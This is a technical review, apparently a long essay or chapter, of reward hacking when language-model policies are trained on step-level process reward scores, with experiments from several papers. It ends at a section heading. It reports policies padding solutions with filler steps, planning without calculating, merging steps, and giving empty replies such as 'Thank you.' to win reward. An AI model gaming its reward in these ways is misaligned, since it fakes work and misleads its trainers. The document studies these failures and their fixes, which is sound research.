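The reply earned a total of 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

The scorer overrated the early steps. "Establish formula." scored 0.96 although it contains no formula. The late steps scored far lower, so the scorer did distinguish them from real reasoning, but each score of 0.13 still adds to the sum, and about forty such steps add as much reward as a right answer. A more accurate scorer would therefore have reduced the reward for padding without removing the incentive to pad.

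Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by padding a model's solution to a word problem about sharing baseball cards and comparing its total reward with the original's. They padded it in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. With plain step scores, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps both greatly raised the total.

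Two common corrections for length did not solve the problem. The first divides each score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into an average. Repeating a high-scoring sentence can still raise the average, and repeating the last sentence enough times did so here. The second subtracts a penalty for each step, but a filler line still raises the total if its score is larger than the penalty. With this correction, all three kinds of padding could still score higher than the original solution.

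### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two rules that put a ceiling on the total. The first, Clip, replaces each score with

$$r_t^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_t - \eta,\ 0),$$

where η is a threshold. A step that scores at least η earns zero and a step below η earns a negative reward. Since no step earns more than zero, the total cannot exceed zero, however many steps the policy writes.

The second rule, Delta, pays differences between neighbouring scores. For a solution of *n* steps,

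$$r_t^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_t - r_{t+1} & \text{if } t < n-1,\\ r_t & \text{if } t = n-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } t = n.\end{cases}$$

The last step earns no process reward because the answer check already covers it. If we add up the rewards from step *t* onwards, each score after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel:

$$(r_t - r_{t+1}) + (r_{t+1} - r_{t+2}) + \dots + (r_{n-2} - r_{n-1}) + r_{n-1} = r_t.$$

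The total for a whole solution is therefore the score of its first step, which is at most 1. For the coat problem, with an invented threshold of 0.7, the totals before any reward for the answer are:

| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 2.83 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Correct, with twenty extra checks | 20.83 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Wrong, five steps | 3.03 | −0.99 | 0.97 |

Clip separates the wrong solution from the two correct ones, while Delta gives all three nearly the same total, so choosing between them depends on the answer check. Delta's scores still matter in training because the algorithm adjusts each step according to the total reward from that step onward, which under Delta is the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. In the wrong solution, step 2 gets credit for its score of 0.95 and step 3 for only 0.31.

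Even with the ceiling, padding can still increase the policy's return. Under Delta, the last step earns only the reward for the answer, while any earlier step also earns its own score. Adding another empty line before finishing therefore brings a higher return than finishing immediately. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, since no line can then earn more than zero. Clip alone favours short solutions because each further step is another chance to lose reward, and only the answer check gives the policy an incentive to write a solution at all.

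Gao and colleagues trained the same small policy with each reward and measured its accuracy on the MATH test set. The "greedy" column shows accuracy when the policy always chose its most probable next token, and the "sampled" column shows accuracy when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
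| Right answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answer and outcome model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answer and summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Right answer and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Right answer and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Right answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Rewarding the policy with summed step scores cut its greedy accuracy to less than half its starting level in the first pass through the training problems, and accuracy fell further after that. Rescaling the scores to a standard range, as earlier work had done, only delayed the decline. With rescaling, greedy accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. The outcome model made no difference, probably because the answer check already supplied the same information without error.

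Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse, but they improved only slightly on the answer check alone. Across six Qwen policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference in greedy accuracy on MATH ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points. Sampled accuracy was higher for every policy, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper also reports that sampled accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose 28 points over the untrained policy. The answer check alone produced 27 of those points, largely because the untrained policy often produced strange characters when sampled.

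### The minimum in place of the sum

Best-of-N selection often rates a solution by its lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame reward hacking mainly on this mismatch. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise the expected minimum. If step *w* has the lowest score, the return from step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

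The steps up to the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they cannot change the minimum. Adding a high-scoring step doesn't increase the return, and adding a very low-scoring one reduces it.

In their scorer, mistaken steps can have negative scores. Take an invented solution with a correct first step, a mistake in the second and a plausible continuation in the third:

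| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2. Wrong | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3. Plausible continuation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The mistaken step has a positive return under the sum because a high-scoring step follows it, but under the minimum its return is negative whatever comes next.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues change the rewards and keep the usual sum. Each score becomes

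$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and the temperature *T* controls how much of the total weight goes to that score. With *T* = 0.1, the value they used, the second step in the example gets almost all the weight. The three rewards are about 0, −0.5 and 0, and the last column of the table shows their sum from each step onwards.

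They trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on the human labels in PRM800K. It averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best open scorer that the benchmark's designers had tested, so the failures that followed did not come from an unusually weak scorer. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with each policy writing eight solutions per problem.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding verifiable rewards to the sum did not prevent the collapse. When the reward was the minimum step score instead, the same policy trained stably for more than 200 updates and reached 49.3%. At about update 270, however, the process reward rose while the share of correct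 answers dropped sharply. This eventually happened in every run that used only step scores.

Summed scores do not always fail this quickly. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues had rewarded Mistral-7B at every step and improved its accuracy. The studies differ in policy, scorer and training algorithm, so the collapse at update 25 does not show how soon other runs will fail. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is still strong evidence against summing, because they changed the rule for combining scores while using the same scorer and policy.

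### Three exploits and their causes

Cheng and colleagues sort the hacking they saw into three kinds. In the first, the policy describes how it would solve a problem but never solves it. For example, one policy was asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms and wrote seven steps with headings, suggesting suitable identities. The last step was an instruction to add the results and obtain a final value, but the policy had not produced any results.

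Summing the scores encourages this because planning steps rarely contain an error. In one real solution from the paper, three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, while four of the six calculation steps that followed had negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six calculation steps had negative returns, so training would make planning more likely and calculation less likely. Under the minimum rule, all nine returns were negative, with the largest penalty at the first wrong step. In the earlier experiment, "Establish formula." had benefited from the same preference for steps that announce work without doing it.

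In the second exploit, the policy writes its whole solution as one step. The cause was a flawed baseline, the amount the algorithm subtracts from a return to judge whether a solution did better than expected. One version subtracted the average reward per step once for every remaining step. Suppose two solutions both have a total reward of 0.8 and the average is 0.2 per step. A two-step solution then gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and an eight-step solution gets 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8.

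The training code split solutions at double line breaks, so the policy learned to stop writing them. In one example, it wrote its solution for the length of a triangle's median as a single block and answered √545 instead of 30. The scorer could give that block only one number, so it could not score the steps separately. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies trained with generative scorers have also learned to split or merge steps for reward.

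The third exploit appeared in the runs that used only the minimum of the step scores. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and received a high reward. A step scorer reads the text only up to the step it is scoring, so its score cannot account for the missing solution. "Thank you." is an odd first step, but it contains no mathematical mistake. The minimum rule also encourages such replies, because each real step risks lowering the minimum and an empty reply avoids that risk.

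This exploit may be avoidable, although Cheng and colleagues call it inevitable with the current architecture of discriminative scorers. A developer could mark the end of each solution and train the scorer to reject solutions that end without an answer, or give no reward to a reply without one. Either change would block empty replies, though the policy might then find another exploit. Cheng and colleagues addressed the problem by checking some of the answers.

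### Checking a tenth of the answers

Cheng and colleagues gave known answers to a random tenth of the training problems, about 800 in all. A right answer to one of these earned an extra reward of 1, and the other problems used only step scores. These are the average accuracies over the five benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Answer checks on all problems | Step scores only | Step scores, checks on a tenth |
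|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Mixing the rewards gave the best result for all three policies. Training was about as stable as with answer checks alone, and runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

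The headline gain, from 48.3% to 53.3%, is less solid than it looks. Here is how it breaks down by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Answer checks only | Mixed rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 82.6% | +3.2 |
| Minerva | 36.8% | 37.1% | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8% | 44.1% | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | −3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 82.5% | +22.5 |

AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so the jump there is nine more right answers. It contributes 4.5 points to the 5-point average gain across the five benchmarks. The other four benchmarks improved by an average of 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, 3.8 points, but its gain is more convincing because four of the five benchmarks improved by 4 to 5 points each. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.7 points, half of that from two more right answers among the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

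All these figures come from the best checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, from each training run. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes every method look better. It especially favours the runs that used step scores alone, because it leaves out their eventual collapse. A developer without known answers to check against might not notice that the policy had started to get worse, because the reward keeps rising.

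Suppose a tenth of the problems have their answers checked, an empty reply scores 0.2 more than an honest attempt under the minimum rule, and honest attempts are right 80% of the time. The policy can't tell which problems have a check, so an honest attempt earns an average of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from the checks, which is less than the empty reply's 0.2 advantage. By this simple calculation, a few checks work only if the exploit has a small advantage or the policy seldom tries it.

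*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* later repeated the experiments with the code and settings of Cheng and colleagues but a different scorer, a 14-billion-parameter model also trained on PRM800K. It used three random seeds for each run. When step scores were the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B began to write empty replies at around update 30. Also checking a tenth of the answers did not reliably help. One of the three such runs with Qwen2.5-7B failed before update 50, and at least one with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended in hacking.

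The mixed reward could still be useful before the collapse. At the last checkpoint before hacking, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when rewarded by answer checks alone. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2%, slightly below its 47.7% with answer checks alone.

The scorer that gives the paper its title learned without labels, from the probabilities that its underlying language model gave for steps being right or wrong. It was harder to hack. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training on its scores alone with no sign of hacking, although Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to stop after a single step. Mixing its scores with checks on a tenth of the answers beat answer checks alone by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0 points for the three policies. A second group's experiments therefore also show a benefit from mixing, but it is usually smaller than 5 points and depends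 on the scorer.

Answer checks can also reward bad solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at update 365. Until update 360, no solution with a right answer had been highly repetitive. Then some long, repetitive ones reached the right answer, the check rewarded them, and the policy began to repeat itself everywhere within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from solutions that an automatic measure flagged as repetitive, the policy switched to near-synonyms, which the measure could not detect.

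Other designs use the step scores more selectively. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses them only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. In GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem, the answer check provides no guidance in that case. This happened for 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and for 82.9% of problems in a harder collection. If at least one sampled answer is right and another is wrong, only the answer check counts, so a high step score cannot override it.

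When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all sampled solutions to the problem and divides by their standard deviation, so a trick that raises all the sums equally brings no advantage. Padding lengthens some solutions and not others, so this mathematical guarantee doesn't cover it. In the experiments, the method still reduced reward hacking and raised average accuracy by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

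Another option is to use step rewards early in training and then remove them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on video-editing agents, with a judge model scoring each turn. When the weight on these scores was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished video fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result, much like the policy that planned without calculating. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. A developer still needs a way to check results, and must remove the scores before the policy learns to exploit them.

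### Tying each score to the outcome

Conditional reward modelling keeps the sum but changes what the scorer learns, so that the total has a meaning. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, the scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that step *t* takes the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still sound after step *t* is then

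$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k),$$

and for a complete solution of *n* steps, $S_n$ is the probability that the final answer is right. Each step earns the change in the logarithm of this probability:

$$r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1 - h_t).$$

When we add up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\log S_n$, so the policy can increase the sum only by raising the estimated probability of a right answer.

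This combines the main properties of Clip and Delta, because no step can earn more than zero and the total depends on a single quantity. If we treat the scores in the coat problem as values of $1 - h_t$, the correct three-step solution earns −0.18 and the wrong one −3.09. Padding the correct solution with twenty checks that score 0.90 now lowers its total to −2.28.

$S_n$ is just the product of the step scores, which is a familiar formula, but the scorer is trained differently. When a solution's answer is right, the loss pushes the whole product towards 1. When the answer is wrong, one term pushes the product towards 0 and another trains the scorer to identify the step where the solution went wrong. An ordinary scorer learns each step's label separately, and its loss doesn't make the product match the outcome.

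The researchers trained their conditional scorer, an ordinary step scorer and the Process Q-value Model on the same *Math-Shepherd* data. They then used each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without answer checks. With the ordinary scorer and the Process Q-value Model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions became long and almost entirely repetitive. In one example, the policy made an error in an arithmetic sequence, then repeated the line "Sum of the first 9 terms:" and ended with fragments such as "Let9". With the conditional scorer, training remained stable and accuracy improved. The policy also used more phrases such as "let's check", but this does not establish that it checked anything.

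The policy's average accuracy over six benchmarks was as follows:

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step scorer | 36.9% |
| Process Q-value Model | 36.6% |
| PURE (minimum rule), no answer checks | 42.2% |
| Answer checks only | 43.7% |
| Conditional scorer, no answer checks | 48.5% |
| Conditional scorer and answer checks | 49.7% |

The conditional scorer beat answer checks by 4.9 points, although it needed no known answers during policy training. About two thirds of that lead comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. On AIME 2024, accuracy dropped from 43.3% to 33.3% when the researchers added answer checks, which suggests that scores on such small benchmarks can vary a lot. On the other four benchmarks, the conditional scorer led by an average of 2.3 points.

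A further experiment tested whether the logarithm explains the improvement. The researchers applied it to the scores of the two rival models, and in a third run they rewarded the conditional scorer's policy with $1 - h_t$, without the logarithm. All three runs soon ended in hacking, with solutions becoming very short. All three policies scored 71.4% on MATH-500, about the same as Cheng and colleagues had measured for this policy before any training. The method therefore seems to need both the logarithm and the scorer's new training.

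Shrinking is expected in the two rivals with the logarithm, because each extra step lowers the total reward. It is harder to explain in the third run, where each step still added a positive amount and padding should have raised the total. The sum evidently creates an incentive to pad, but which exploit a policy finds also depends on the scorer and on the responses the policy happens to sample.

The paper derives its reward from potential-based shaping, a method that adds the change in some measure of progress to an existing reward. By a well-known theorem, this does not change which policies are best under the original reward. But without answer checks, the original reward is zero at every step, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy gives right answers. The policy maximises the scorer's estimate of $\log S_n$, and a wrong solution that the scorer rates as almost certainly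 right earns nearly the highest possible total.

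## Is a step scorer still exploitable when its scores are not added up?

Adding up the scores does not seem to be the only cause of reward hacking, since the runs in which Cheng and colleagues used the minimum step score as the reward ended in empty replies. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested two alternatives to summing, using two Skywork scorers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. A Skywork score estimates the chance of success, so they used the last step's score as the reward for a solution. The Qwen scorer was trained to find the first mistake, so they used the minimum step score.

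Under either rule, a policy can't gain reward by adding filler lines. The researchers looked for other weaknesses by editing finished solutions, searching for text that raises scores, and training policies on the scores.

### Edits to finished solutions

GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning unchanged, and GPT-4o also checked that they had. The other four broke the match between question and solution or added an unfounded assumption. The researchers inspected edits by hand when the score moved by more than 0.5. These are the average changes for the two larger scorers:

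| Edit | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| More words | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Fewer words | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| New order within a step | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |

Rewording hardly affected either scorer. Extra words did not raise the scores, although *CoLD* found that longer steps consistently scored higher. Changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect, as Xu and colleagues found with the smaller Skywork scorer.

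Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these scorers detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. The Qwen column is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Changing the numbers in a question leaves its solution just as fluent, yet it lowered the average score by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Skywork column looks worse, but some of those small drops may be justified. In one example, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 to a problem about remainders. If the rest of the solution ignores the assumption and reaches the right answer, a score that predicts success need not fall much. A score that judges correctness should still fall, and the Qwen scorer's usually did. The aggregation rules also differ. One bad step is enough to lower a minimum, whereas the last score can recover.

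The paper is inconsistent on swapped questions. According to its main text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with most drops around 0.8, and Qwen largely misses them. But in the appendix averages shown above, Qwen reacts more strongly than Skywork.

The same appendix gives Skywork's average drop as 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Whatever the shape of the distribution, these figures mean that at most a fifth of its scores fell by 0.7 or more, which contradicts the typical drop of 0.8 given in the text. Qwen's average drop of 0.32 and standard deviation of 0.35 mean that at least 45% of its scores changed, so the text overstates how often they stayed the same.

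The error may be in the appendix, which lists identical averages and standard deviations for Skywork on swapped and missing questions. This could be a copying mistake. Xu and colleagues found that the larger Skywork scorer lost nearly all its benefit in choosing solutions when given the wrong question, so it does seem to detect swaps. There is no such outside evidence for Qwen, and it remains unclear which of the two scorers detects swaps better.

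An appendix caption introduces a second contradiction. According to the caption, Qwen misses unfounded assumptions, but the main text and the table both show that its scores collapsed for many solutions containing them and barely moved for others.

### A search for text that raises scores

Edits by GPT-4o show how a scorer treats mistakes not designed to fool it. Tiwari and colleagues also ran an automated search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then tried the text that raised scores most on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

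The search worked on the smallest scorer, raising the average score on the new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. With the larger Skywork scorer, the average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and with Qwen it fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

The researchers think the minimum rule explains Qwen's resistance, since text that raises one step's score can lower another's. But the larger Skywork scorer resisted almost as well using the last score, so the rule can't be the only protection. Size and training data may matter more. The search was also meant to raise Qwen's scores on the solutions it used, but it lowered them from 0.658 to 0.437, which may only mean that the method works poorly on Qwen. Eight solutions are also too few to show that a scorer is safe.

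### Training on the last score and on the minimum

The reinforcement learning runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using the scorer as the only source of reward.

| | Skywork 1.5B, last score | Qwen 7B, minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy | peaked at 3–4% | fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | elaborate but flawed solutions | one opening sentence |

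With the Qwen scorer, the policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The "Thank you." replies in Cheng and colleagues' runs were the same exploit.

This exploit would not work against an accurate forecast of success. After that opening sentence, the policy's chance of solving an AIME problem is still only a few percent, so the score should be equally low. The Skywork policy had to write something that looked like a promising solution, and it learned to do that without solving more problems. What the score measures therefore affects which exploit works, but neither kind of score prevented hacking here.

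The labels can also change the exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the empty replies appeared only with the scorer trained on human labels. That scorer differed from the unsupervised one in both its labels and its training method. To separate these causes, the researchers trained another scorer on the PRM800K solutions with ordinary supervised learning, using the unsupervised scorer's labels instead of the human ones.

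The empty replies disappeared, which suggests the labels caused them. The policy still hacked the reward, this time by writing its whole solution as one long step. Under the minimum rule, a solution with one step has only one chance of a low score.

A scorer can fail even when the policy never receives its scores as rewards. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes such a case for agents, language models that complete a task over several actions. The scorer only ranks two of the policy's responses, and the policy learns to prefer the one ranked higher. With a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward on validation tasks kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests this happened because the policy had moved too far from the scorer's training data and because there was too little of that data.

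### How much of the reward was style?

The Skywork policy's reward might have risen because its reasoning improved, even if it didn't quite reach the right answers. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
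| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain. The researchers therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style.

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, and a scorer can also overrate a flawed argument because of its structure or formulas, which rewording would not change.

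The 43% may be too high, because the researchers did not include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rewording lowers scores in general. In the earlier test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork scorer's scores by 0.02 on average. If it lowers the smaller scorer's scores on ordinary solutions by the same amount, the share falls to about 38%.

Still, a drop of 0.169 is about eight times that earlier average. The scorers' different sizes may explain part of the gap. The other likely reason is that the policy learned during training to use phrases that this scorer overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. A developer who tested a scorer only by rewording existing solutions would have wrongly concluded that style hardly affected it.

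### A policy that could hardly solve the problems

These runs were an unusually hard test for the scorers. An accuracy of 3–4% on AIME 2024 is about one right answer. Suppose a policy solves such problems 1% of the time and GRPO compares eight solutions to each one. All eight will be wrong 92% of the time, and the policy can then learn only which wrong solutions the scorer rates higher.

A perfect scorer would rate all eight near zero and give the policy almost nothing to learn from. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so even small errors in these scores matter. Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 affect the policy as much as scores of 0.2 and 0.4 would. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against the scorers by itself, but they also gave high rewards to solutions that were nearly all wrong, which is strong evidence against them.

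The minimum rule can work for much longer on problems that a policy is able to solve, as it did for Cheng and colleagues, so we should not assume that the collapse in *Reward Under Attack* would happen as quickly on such problems.

The runs also lacked the verifiable reward that many developers would add. It would probably have changed little at first, because an answer check gives no guidance on a problem when every sampled solution is wrong.

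The paper's abstract makes the result look more uniform than it was by combining figures from two runs. Only the Qwen run had rewards above 0.9, while the accuracy below 4% and the 43% share for style come from the Skywork run.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried step scorers while building its reasoning model R1, and its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists them under "Unsuccessful Attempts". It gives three reasons:

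- In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and a second rule rewarded the required format. With only these rewards, R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, improved its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a large policy can learn to reason without step scores, but it doesn't show that step scores would have made the result worse.

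The third reason has less evidence behind it than its wording suggests. The report cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied reward models for whole responses, and gives no measurements from the failed attempts. The one case of hacking that DeepSeek documents involved an outcome reward model for helpfulness. As training continued, that model's reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek limited the hacking by using such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage.

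*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, outside training, step scorers are good at reranking a policy's best responses and helpful in guided search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were limited compared with the extra computation they needed. It adds that its own failures with step scorers do not prove the approach unworkable.

### Updating the scorer during training

A frozen scorer keeps rewarding an exploit for as long as the policy uses it. If developers retrained the scorer on the policy's latest solutions, it could learn to give the exploit lower scores, but thousands of new steps would need labels after every update. Labelling them with rollouts takes about ten times as many completions as sampling the solutions alone, according to *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

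Their method, PRIME, avoids step labels by using an implicit step scorer, which gives each token $y_t$ the reward

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token, and β was 0.05. A token that is twice as probable under the scorer as under the reference model gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The reward is negative if the token is less probable under the scorer than under the reference model.

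The sum of these rewards over a whole solution is β times the log-ratio for the complete text. Training applies a sigmoid to this sum and treats the output as the predicted probability that the answer is right. The only label it needs is the result of the answer check, which the policy's training already requires.

In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. It then updates the scorer on the remaining solutions, computes a reward for every token, combines the token rewards with the reward for the answer, and updates the policy. If the policy began to answer everything with one empty sentence, the program would mark those replies wrong and the next scorer update would lower their rewards.

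Cui and colleagues compared a frozen scorer with updated ones by measuring how accurately each distinguished the policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high but fell during training, while the updated scorers' accuracy rose. Updating also gave better results when both runs started from the same scorer, so the benefit did not come from a better starting point.

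A scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples did worse than one that started as a copy of the initial policy. The copy gave every token a reward of zero at first and learned only from the policy's own solutions. The researchers suspect that the extra examples, which other models wrote, worsened the distribution shift.

They then compared PRIME with answer checks alone, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 240 updates:

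| Benchmark | Answer checks only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| AMC | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | 73.2% | 78.2% |
| Minerva | 36.4% | 39.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| LeetCode | 28.3% | 31.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Average | 38.1% | 41.0% |

The published average for answer checks is 36.9%, but the seven results in that column average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead is 2.9 points, not 4.1. The lead is fairly convincing because it is spread over six of the seven benchmarks. PRIME also needed only 40% as many updates to reach the same share of right answers in training. After 592 updates, its published average was 43.9%.

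PRIME adds its token rewards together and still trained without a reported collapse. Whether scores are added up therefore does not by itself determine whether hacking occurs. PRIME does have protections that the failed runs lacked. Its rewards can be negative, so extra text does not automatically raise the total, and every solution also gets a reward from the answer check.

Cui and colleagues always combined the scorer with answer checks, so their experiments don't show whether an updated scorer could guide a policy safely by itself. The scorer also couldn't be updated this way on problems without known answers, where a learned reward would be most valuable. PRIME addresses DeepSeek's complaint about the cost of new labels, but developers still have to train and run a second model alongside the policy.

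This scorer also differs from the classifiers in the other experiments. It learns to predict whether a solution ends in a right answer and distributes that score over the solution's tokens. The comparison above tests whether these token rewards help the policy learn, which they could do without identifying where a solution goes wrong.

Later work tries to relax the need for right-or-wrong answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says that PRIME applies only to tasks whose outcome is a plain success or failure. This is slightly too strict, because Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the outcome for programming problems. The newer method updates its scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task, training it to give the better one a higher total, so it needs a way to rank two attempts but no fixed standard of success.

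### Developers' reports in 2026

Two technical reports from 2026 describe rewards that do not use discriminative step scorers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose only training problems that a program can check, so they did not have to train a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", meaning the direction in which training pushes the policy.

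*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise relies on rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model and judges responses against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains this judging along with the policy's other abilities. The replaced models had learned from human preferences, so the change is not evidence against step scorers in particular.

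Two reports cannot show what most developers do, and companies may leave failed or secret methods out of their reports. Both reports also concern the rewards used in training, so a developer could follow either approach and still use a step scorer to choose among finished solutions, which *DeepSeek-R1* reported was a helpful use of step scorers.

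## Do step scorers work on harder problems and on other models' solutions?

A step scorer learns from one set of problems and from solutions by particular policies. In use, it may have to score solutions to harder problems or solutions by a different policy. These changes often occur together, because developers try their strongest policies on the hardest problems, but they can cause scoring errors in different ways.

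On a harder problem, the scorer may lack the mathematics to judge a step. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on checking the solutions in ProcessBench and on solving the same problems. Qwen2.5-32B judged 73% of the solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 31% when it could not. Some of this difference arises because harder problems are harder both to solve and to check, but the figures were still 60% and 22% on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems alone. These models wrote out their checks, whereas a step scorer outputs a score without written working.

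A policy other than the one that produced the scorer's training data may use unfamiliar wording, divide its reasoning into longer or shorter steps, or make mistakes that are rare in that data. If the training labels came from rollouts, they also depend on whether the original policy could reach the correct answer from each step, so the scorer may give low scores to good steps that only a stronger policy can use.

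### What ProcessBench contains

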